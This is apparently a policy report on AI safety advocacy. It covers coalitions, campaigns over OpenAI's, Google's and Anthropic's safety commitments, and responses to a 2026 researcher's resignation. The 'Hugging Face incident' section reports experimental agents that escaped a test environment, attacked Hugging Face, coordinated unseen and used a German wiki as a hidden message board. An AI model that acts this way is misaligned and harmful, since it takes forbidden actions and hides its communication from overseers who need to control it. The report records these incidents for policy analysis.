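Partners have also changed the message. The campaigning site Eko invites the public to sign *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* by accusing billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman of "treating the entire world as a laboratory" and by citing rising energy and healthcare bills. By September more than a million people had signed it, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*. Some may have signed because of their energy bills and may not expect their names to be cited in Congress as support for banning superintelligence.

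### From a declaration to a standing body

On 15 September 2026, some of the same people launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Project Liberty announced in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition's co-founders include Frank McCourt, the businessman who founded Project Liberty, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Both organisations sit on the steering committee with Mila, a Canadian AI research institute; the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation; and a group called Ergo Impact.

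Besides coordinating policy, the Pro-Human AI Coalition has workstreams for designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", helping countries other than the United States and China work together, creating demand for better AI products, and testing which campaign messages move people to act. In early December, when the coalition was less than three months old, there was no public sign that it had changed a law or a company's plans.

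The work on messages is useful to any campaign, but opponents can use it to question a campaign's sincerity. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but attacks organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. An alliance in which each group campaigns on its own concern is less exposed to this charge than a safety group that talks about harm to children because that message polled well.

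### The case for ordinary people

Transformer argued in spring 2026 that safety groups would never match the industry's money, and that customers, workers, investors and voters hold the real power over large companies. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, described job losses, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of one disease: unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power. On this view, people who protest about the symptoms are already allies.

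The article also cites a 2025 survey by the group Seismic in which existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. It concludes that extinction risk may get onto the agenda only alongside other causes. In the institute's own poll, however, 69% of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, nearly as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. Both results can be right, because people will agree to a prohibition when a pollster suggests it but think about other things when they vote. Politicians who notice this can drop the prohibition without losing many votes, so the Seismic survey also supports the fear that a broad alliance would give up its demands on extinction risk first.

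*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* calls for at least part of the community to go to town halls, unions and churches and talk to people as equals. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is trying something similar. It tells the public that AI should help people rather than replace them, and hopes to make safeguards an issue in the 2028 election. It ultimately wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that nobody can control.

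In February 2026, Miller announced in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* that PauseAI's British branch would protest with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on harms AI already causes. In his experience, the vast majority of people in AI safety liked big-tent protests in theory but had misgivings about actually working with groups that don't emphasise extinction. He kept the two groups' brands, sign-up pages and demands separate so that people who came for PauseAI's message would still hear it.

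One person who replied thought the main problem was getting people to understand that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human and that nobody knows how to control it. In this person's view, talk of present harms mostly distracts from that. A coalition would be useful if a feasible policy already existed and needed more votes, but the policies this person thought adequate, such as an international pause, are so drastic that politicians would adopt them only if they understood the danger. This is a good objection to replacing the argument about superintelligence with a more popular one, but it has less force against Miller's arrangement, in which PauseAI kept making the argument about superintelligence to a larger crowd.

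Organizers can also keep control by letting people bring any worry but asking everyone to support the same demand. *You should come to the AI protest* said that marchers would include people concerned about water use or child safety, though the protest called only for a conditional pause. A pause suits this approach better than most safety policies because it gives nearly every opponent of AI part of what they want. Hardly anyone outside the safety community would march for rules on protecting model files from theft, for example.

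### Hiding disagreement behind a shared word

Some people in the community speak of "conflationary alliances", in which people support the same word but mean different things by it. Members don't want to define the word, because any definition would drive some of them away. "Pro-human" could easily work like this. A union may take it to mean that people keep their jobs, a pastor that machines don't replace family, and a safety researcher that people can still switch the machines off. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly and did every job would meet the researcher's definition but not the union's.

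Alliances between AI safety groups and groups with other concerns about AI work best when opposing a policy, as the fights over preemption showed. Members have to agree on exactly what they want once someone offers to write a law for them.

Leicht worried in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that to work with displaced workers, safety groups would have to sound sceptical of technology and comfortable with left-wing labour policy. Security officials who wanted help after an AI-enabled attack might then distrust them. Since outsiders see all safety groups as one cluster, each group's choice of allies affects the rest. Leicht thought the failure of SB 1047, an ambitious bill backed by a few groups, had hurt most of the others in this way.

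His answer was for different organisations to make more alliances. One group would be openly Republican, another would work with unions, a third would do neutral research, and they would sometimes disagree in public. If the union group's alliance failed, the others could point to their record of disagreeing with it. Partisan and specialist groups could also raise money from donors who would never fund a general AI safety organisation.

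This would work only if the groups were independent. Opponents already search for shared funders and former colleagues, and would soon notice if five groups were really one organisation. Leicht also warns against such pretence and calls for groups with new ideas of their own. A single declaration signed by everybody goes against his advice, because a scandal at the Future of Life Institute would embarrass every partner. But signatories can still campaign in their own way, as Eko and the AFL-CIO's institute have shown.

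Some partners have taken up the safety groups' central worry, human extinction. In November 2026 Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and two other organisations asked a California court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new AI models. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*, the complaint cites AI agents that escaped control and warnings that everyone on Earth could die, while Heat Initiative's chief executive also spoke of chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative had both signed the declaration. The summer's incidents, rather than the alliance, may have changed their minds, but they did not replace the concern about extinction with their own.

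### Data centres

Residents fight data centres over noise, water and electricity prices. A safety group that joined them would gain allies who know their councillors and turn up to meetings. However, *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives moratoriums on data centres as an example of the demands Leicht fears, which rally supporters but don't necessarily make good policy.

Suppose a company wants to build ten data centres, and thirty counties each have one suitable site. If twelve counties ban them, the company builds all ten in the other eighteen. The bans don't reduce its computing power until more than twenty counties have passed them, and by then it may be building abroad, where American inspectors would have less access. Meanwhile, it can train its next model on the computers it already has. A county's ban doesn't require the company to test that model or give anyone the power to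 stop its release.

A national moratorium would do more, because companies couldn't avoid it by moving to the next county. Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* noted that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in 2026. A long moratorium would slow the growth of computing power in the United States, though other countries could keep building.

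Supporting a local ban on data centres could still help a safety group if the residents later lobbied for federal safety rules. Many might not, because the company can meet their objections without making AI any safer. If it pays for new power lines and moves the cooling fans, the residents can reasonably drop their opposition, and the safety group would lose its allies without having stopped the data centre.

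### The quarrel between ethics and safety

Some of the safety community's most likely allies, researchers in AI ethics, have distrusted it for years. They study problems such as biased hiring software and the mistreatment of workers, and many of them attacked the 2023 pause letter for putting speculative dangers ahead of these. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects both sides' complaints. Ethics researchers accused safety researchers of being a narrow, privileged group who exaggerated what AI could do, drew money and attention away from people AI was already hurting, and helped companies recruit. Safety researchers replied that their critics dismissed the danger with insults instead of arguments and wrongly accused them of a corrupt ideology.

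Bristow and colleagues thought the idea of two camps was mostly a caricature, since many people belong to neither and both camps support many of the same regulations. They thought one of the deepest real disagreements was about how likely uncontrollable AI is, since someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see money spent on the problem as wasted. But even if the two sides agreed on the odds, they would still differ in their values. Safety researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers put people who are already disadvantaged first. The two sides also come from different academic cultures and disagree about how much control developers have over AI's effects on society.

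*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. In 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. This separation means that the few people who work in both fields would be hard to replace as go-betweens. It doesn't necessarily mean hostility, because researchers in any speciality mostly write with their own colleagues.

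Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants to test the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This finding removes one reason for the dispute. But the experiments don't show that funders or legislators can attend to both concerns, and the ethics researchers were mostly complaining about how those groups spend their money and time.

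Advocacy groups seem to have overcome the quarrel more easily than researchers have. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published the People's AI Action Plan with a separate coalition that included the Distributed AI Research Institute, an ethics research centre. Eko and the Economic Security Project signed both the plan and the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### When diverse coalitions win

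In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) examined lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five West European countries, counting a coalition as successful if the outcome matched what it wanted. Coalitions that united different kinds of interests did better than less diverse ones on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but had no such advantage on obscure issues. One explanation is that politicians care more about signs of broad support when the public is paying attention.

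*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2020), a study of more than 4,700 bills, found a similar pattern in the US Congress. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters represented a wide variety of interests, but the number of supporters made no clear difference. This suggests that a letter from a union, a church and a safety group would do more to get a bill taken up than a letter from twenty safety groups.

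AI now gets so much attention that these results should favour broad alliances, at least for bills the public has heard of. A technical rule about how auditors test models may be closer to the obscure issues in Junk's study, where safety groups might do as well alone. Neither study assigned partners at random, so popular proposals may simply have attracted more varied supporters. Both also measured success one issue or bill at a time, by whether the coalition's side won. By that measure, a new child-protection law would be a success for the alliance even if the safety groups had dropped their demand for limits on superintelligence to get it.

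## Campaigns to hold companies to their safety commitments

Some campaigns ask a company only to do what it has already promised, not to accept new rules. This can win support from people who disagree about almost everything else, because they can believe a company should keep its word without believing AI is dangerous.

### From a promise to a campaign

Campaigners start by recording the exact wording of a promise, because companies often edit their policies. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston, monitors AI companies' policies for unannounced changes. It has also tracked which companies kept the commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

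Some breaches are easy to detect, such as a report that never appears, but detecting others requires figures that only insiders can see. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the research team's requests for computing power, which outsiders could not have discovered without inside sources.

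Campaigners also have to work out whether the company has broken a promise or changed it. A company that openly rewrites its policy may not have broken any rule, so its critics must argue that it had no right to abandon the old version. They usually compare versions of the policy for evidence. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a forum post that accuses Anthropic of weakening its responsible scaling policy over several revisions without plainly saying so. The commitments the post lists as lost include planning for pauses and defining each level of safeguards before training models at the level below.

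The next step is to choose who can apply pressure:

- Regulators and attorneys general can sue or withhold approval, but only if the promise has some legal force.
- Investors can refuse to buy shares or can vote against directors.
- Legislators can embarrass a company in public and write its promise into law.
- Staff can object internally or leave.
- Customers can switch to a competitor, though few of them read safety policies.

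Groups then try to press together at a moment when the company needs something from the people they have chosen.

### OpenAI's attempt to leave its nonprofit behind

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to make sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and would receive any profits above a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would get shares and a large charitable budget but would lose control.

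American law gave critics of OpenAI's restructuring unusually strong leverage. A charity's assets have to serve its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. OpenAI was registered in Delaware and headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states could go to court to stop the restructuring. OpenAI was also short of time, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut billions of dollars from its investment if the company hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

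Several groups appealed to the attorneys general separately. Public Citizen wrote to California's attorney general in January 2024, before OpenAI had a formal plan for its conversion. A coalition of California charities and community groups, later called EyesOnOpenAI, wrote a year later and had more than 50 members by April 2025. That month "Not For Private Gain", the letter that nine former OpenAI employees signed, went to both attorneys general. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now owned a competitor, was suing to stop the conversion, and Encode and a group of 12 former OpenAI employees filed briefs in the case.

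The critics wanted different things. The charities mostly wanted the nonprofit to receive the full value of what it was giving up, and OpenAI could have met that demand by paying more. The former employees wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge, because a richer charity without control couldn't stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. These demands didn't conflict as long as both groups were asking the attorneys general to block the same plan.

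On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. It still planned to create the public benefit corporation and remove the caps on profit.

Another "Not For Private Gain" letter that month opposed the new plan. It warned that the nonprofit would be left with little more than the power to choose the company's directors, who would no longer have to put the mission first. In August more than 100 people, including several Nobel laureates, signed a separate open letter asking OpenAI seven questions about what control would mean in practice.

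The attorneys general allowed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, with conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes.

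Critics pointed out that nearly the same people sat on both boards, and Public Citizen doubted that such a foundation would ever overrule the company. The removal of the caps also concerned critics because, if OpenAI became as valuable as its leaders hoped, most of the gains would now go to investors and staff instead of the nonprofit, as they would have under the old structure.

The campaign therefore won the demand that OpenAI could formally grant, but achieved only part of that demand's purpose. The effect of the letters is hard to separate from that of Musk's lawsuit or of the officials, who were already investigating. The letters probably helped most by giving two busy offices legal arguments and showing them that many people would object if they approved the first plan.

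### The subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena documents from the company's critics. NBC News found at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, including Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation.

Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home in August, while he and his wife were having dinner. It asked for his private messages about SB 53, the California bill that Encode was then sponsoring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. Calvin denied that Musk had any part in Encode's work. He said Encode had sent a formal objection and OpenAI had never answered it.

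OpenAI's reason explains some of the requests better than others. Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit, and companies routinely ask who backs the groups that file briefs. But the Midas Project had taken no part in the lawsuit, and it's difficult to see how messages about a state bill would reveal who was paying for Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

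The subpoenas took up time and money, which small groups have little of. Johnston told NBC News that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the subpoenas, and said that making a group uninsurable is another way to restrict what it says. Subpoenas can also discourage groups from coordinating, since a company's lawyers may ask to read any plans they share by email.

### Google's late safety report

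Campaigners made a much narrower accusation over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their most advanced models, and to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short document 22 days later and a more detailed one in late April.

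PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August it organised an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused the company of breaking its promise. They asked Google to publish safety evaluations on a definite timetable, to say who tests its models and when, and to count a model as deployed once the public can use it.

The last request addressed Google's excuse in the spring that the March release was "experimental" and that the report would come when the model was generally available. Google told Time, which broke the news of the letter, that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including tests by outsiders such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

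Google had released a model to millions of people before telling them about its dangers, which the promise seemed meant to prevent. But the promise set no publication date and allowed companies to withhold sensitive commercial information. The parliamentarians also couldn't penalise Google for breaking it. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a report on the model's severe risks at the same time. The letter may have contributed to this, as may the laws that were about to require such reports.

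### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's critics were responding to the company's open withdrawal of a promise. The first version of its responsible scaling policy, published in 2023, committed Anthropic not to train or release models beyond certain levels of risk without the required safeguards, even if this meant stopping while its competitors carried on. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment.

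Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) describes what replaced it. Anthropic will consider delaying development if it is in the lead and judges that continuing would materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards could set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn.

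The new promise has one advantage over the old one: a rival considering stricter safeguards can expect Anthropic to adopt them too, so it has less to fear from competition. But if every company promised only to match the others, they could all keep their word while doing very little. The condition about being in the lead is also a problem, because companies in a close race can each deny that they are ahead.

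People with quite different worries reacted to the change. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called it the removal of a core safety commitment. A forum copy, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them again. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do, and said the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

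No joint campaign followed at the time. The change came in the same month as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the centre's newsletter covered both in one issue. Many people who would have objected to the new policy were probably busy defending the company, which was risking its business to keep two other promises.

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic cited the policy in its defence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Coxon had accused the whole industry of recklessness, so this could be true without rebutting his criticism.

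### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose title borrows an insult that Musk often uses. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, of benefiting from a reputation for safety while quietly weakening its pledges, and of lobbying for rules that suit itself. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

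The statement's authorship is a little unclear. The Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said the centre "joined" a coalition in signing it. Six days later, the centre's newsletter, by Hiscott and Hendrycks, said the centre had led the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the centre.

The National counted at least 80 signatories on the first day, and by 24 November there were more than 1,000. The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The leaders of the Future of Life Institute, MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI also signed, as did John Sherman, with whom the centre had parted ways over his remarks about burning down laboratories.

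The accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were the most surprising signatories. Guillaume Verdon, who founded their movement under the name Beff Jezos, signed, as did Émile Torres, one of the movement's fiercest critics. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) argues that the text was vague enough for almost anyone to sign, and questions some signatories' motives. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, although he left in 2025 and started a firm to invest in safety research.

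Both sides could endorse the accusation that Anthropic's lobbying is self-serving, but for different reasons. Safety advocates think Anthropic has pushed for rules that are too weak, while Verdon fears that it will lock its competitors into safety requirements. If a senator asked the signatories what law to pass, the two sides would give opposite answers. Hendrycks told reporters that the coalition disagreed about nearly everything except that what Anthropic builds contradicts what it says about safety.

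Some critics of the company still refused to sign. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for AI models that anyone can download, believes that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong. Hendrycks wrote that many safety groups had privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or future funding. He didn't name them, and as the organiser he had an interest in explaining their absence this way. Others think it helps to have a careful company at the frontier. Calvin, whose list of complaints overlaps with the statement's, wasn't among the first signatories. Neither were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed all three of the community's best-known statements.

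If Hendrycks is right about the funding, conditional pledges wouldn't have helped much. A large group of signatories protects employees because a company can't easily dismiss everyone, but it doesn't stop a charity's individual donors at Anthropic from quietly giving their money to someone else.

### Charges and answers

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), its spokesperson later said that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. Dario Amodei had already answered most of the accusations in his October reply to Calvin.

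| Accusation | What critics cite | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| It races to build self-improving AI | The "virtuous cycle" in its filing to investors, in which each model helps to build the next | A careful company has the most influence over others from the frontier |
| It weakened its pledges | The February revision | It needs flexibility, because stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace |
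| It lobbies for rules that suit it | Its resistance to bills in California and New York, and its leaked federal draft | It supported California's SB 53 when this was politically dangerous, and wanted a stronger version |
| It uses safety as a brand | Its appeals to investors, employees and the public | It has made many costly decisions for safety |

Amodei's list of Anthropic's sacrifices, in the reply that Zvi reprinted, includes the delayed model, the strict biology filters and the clash with the Pentagon, which he thought could have seriously damaged the company. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries. It supports limits on chip exports to China, although this has caused trouble with partners it depends on. The list also includes the company's recent gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

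These decisions are good evidence against the idea that safety is only a brand, because a company that cared only about its image could have protected it with smaller sacrifices. Some are weaker evidence than others, since limits on chip exports also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But none of them disproves the first accusation, because a company can make real sacrifices and still be racing. The word "quietly" in the statement may fit some of the earlier revisions, but Anthropic published the February one and gave its reasons.

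### After the share sale

Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Mark Levine, New York City's chief financial officer, asked Anthropic to postpone its IPO until it resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace. Max Tegmark urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". Investors still bought more than $81 billion of shares. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon was among the speakers. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close that day, and its value later fell towards $1 trillion, though there is no sign that the statement caused the fall.

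Eleven days after the sale, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought Anthropic was doing more than delaying training, because it was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

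The MisAnthropic Statement cannot have caused the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's filing of 26 October, three weeks before the statement, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The newsletter also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It still believes that some delay took place, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

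### What gave critics leverage

The campaigns differed in who could make the company listen:

| | OpenAI's restructuring | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The MisAnthropic Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal lever | Two attorneys general could sue to stop it | None, as the promise was voluntary | None over the safety policy |
| Main demand | Keep the nonprofit in control | Publish safety reports on a definite timetable | None beyond rejecting the company's attempt to gain power |
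| Deadline | End of 2025, set by an investor | None | The start of trading |
| What followed | The nonprofit kept formal control, with safety conditions but no profit caps | Google published a risk report with its next major model | The sale went ahead |

A deadline helps campaigners only if someone can withhold what the company needs by then. OpenAI needed two officials not to object, and each could bargain with it. Anthropic needed buyers for its shares, but a worried investor who stayed away would have left more shares for others. The American regulator that reviews share sales checks whether a company has disclosed its risks, not whether those risks are acceptable. Anthropic's prospectus had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

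The statement could have addressed a smaller group, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This independent body can elect most of the company's directors, even now that the public owns shares. A letter asking the trustees to restore the promise to pause would have made a specific demand of people with the power to meet it. But it would probably have lost the accelerationists' support, because they don't want anyone to pause.

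Since January 2026, campaigners have also been able to invoke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Midas Project did so in February, when it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The law would not have helped campaigners challenge Anthropic's revision of its plan that same month, because a company may change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

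## Responding within hours to resignations and incidents

A campaign over a company's promises can take months, because critics have to compare documents and find someone with power over the company. But after a resignation or an accident, they have a few days before news coverage fades, so what they achieve depends heavily on what they prepared beforehand.

### Why sudden events matter

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments ignore some ideas for years and then suddenly adopt them. He described three streams that mostly run separately: the problems people worry about, the policies specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which an advocate can join all three. It may close because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, the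 public loses interest, or nobody has a workable proposal. A good proposal usually takes longer to develop than the window stays open, so successful advocates tend to have one ready beforehand.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the events that open these windows. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a risk of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Birkland found that the amount of damage did not determine the political response. After earthquakes, American scientists and engineers were organised enough to press Congress for better preparation, but no comparable group formed around hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. A proposal may also wait years for a focusing event. Congress had argued about a comprehensive oil spill law for some 14 years before the tanker Exxon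 Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and passed one 17 months later.

To respond within hours, AI safety groups need demands, spokespeople and contacts in place before an event. Writing a demand takes an afternoon, but getting ten groups to accept it can take weeks. Reporters on deadline and senators' aides phone people who have been reliable before. Some groups have also begun to build their own audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety advocates were turning to social video after a decade of addressing elite institutions. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said that much of the public now gets its information from online creators.

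### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack when several of them left the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The models had worked together without their developers noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the misbehaviour had gone on for months and that OpenAI sometimes took weeks to learn of a hack. A reader replied that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had found that the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but that this rarely stopped them.

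The disclosure on 21 July 2026 fits Birkland's definition well, even though the behaviour behind it had built up slowly. The damage was limited, but the incident suggested what more capable models might do.

The quickest responses built on earlier work. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days later, but they had published an earlier draft in June. "Pacing the Frontier" followed on the seventh day and had probably been in preparation beforehand too. Between the two, Leong opened the forum thread to ask what the effective altruism community should do with the attention, which suggests that at least part of the community had no plan.

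Leong expected the attention to fade, but further disclosures sustained it. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major incidents by early September. In one, OpenAI's agents had used an old German-language wiki as a message board, and the company had apparently known for months before disclosing this. Moody thought the word "rogue" made the agents sound too human and obscured what had gone wrong. Groups that respond quickly have good reason to avoid such words, since an exaggeration on the first day is easy for opponents to refute.

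### Coxon's resignation, hour by hour

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on the early stages of training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. Times in the table are in New York time. A step is marked "documented" if a primary record or several independent outlets support it, "reported" if it rests on one side's account or on unnamed sources, and "suspected" if someone has inferred it.

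| When | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Coxon decides to leave, then asks friends and people in AI safety for advice | Reported, by Coxon |
| Beforehand | He arranges an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal | Documented |
| Beforehand | Advocacy groups hear of the plan and agree to share his posts | Suspected |
| 7:46 p.m. | The Journal publishes its story, about 18 minutes early | Reported |
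| 8:04 p.m. | Coxon posts a thread of seven messages on X | Documented |
| By about 8:19 p.m. | Three AI policy advocates share it | Reported |
| 9:27 p.m. | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says Coxon is right | Documented, though the exact minute is only reported |
| Overnight | The thread reaches nearly 76 million views | Reported |
| Late next morning | Senator Bernie Sanders cites Coxon, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois follows 42 minutes later | Reported |
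| During 9 September | A public relations firm tries to book an interview for Coxon | Reported |
| During 9 September | The thread passes 115 million views | Documented |

Most of the exact times come from Amuse on X, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, but two of them can be checked. Each X post's ID number encodes when it was posted, and the ID in the link given by paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) works out to 8:04 p.m. in New York. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported Hubinger's reply by 3:33 a.m., which is consistent with 9:27 p.m.

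Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, identified the first people to share the thread as Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) repeated the names. Their speed doesn't prove that anyone had warned them, because people in AI argue about news on X as it happens, as Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) explains. But Coxon's account had almost no followers, so it would be surprising if all three had found the thread by chance within 15 minutes.

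The thread soon spread well beyond that circle. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic çalışanı Coxon'un istifası, geniş yankı uyandırdı* lists the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the commentators Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball among those who responded. The view counts overstate the audience because X counts a person again each time they see a post.

Support from current Anthropic employees probably did more for Coxon's credibility than the early shares. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Their statements made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who had misunderstood the company.

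### Was it orchestrated?

The next day, Thayer called the thread the start of a well-funded publicity operation, and David Sacks soon made a similar case on the *All-In* podcast. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) translates the remarks into French and gives the argument: a nearly empty account had reached an enormous audience in a day, the Journal had plainly had the story in advance, the first three people to spread it all worked for groups with money from Jaan Tallinn, and Coxon had revealed no document or data that wasn't already public.

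Lambert accepted much of this description but drew a different conclusion. He called the launch "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspected that Coxon had told advocacy groups about it in private chats beforehand, perhaps that morning, and asked them to publicize it, which he considered normal practice. He thought nobody involved, including Coxon, had expected the thread to spread so widely.

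Later reporting suggested closer coordination than Coxon had admitted. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered "Not at all". Two weeks later the news site Pirate Wires reported that DEY Ideas + Influence, a communications firm that represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been working with Coxon. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says the Pirate Wires report drew on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview, also on 9 September.

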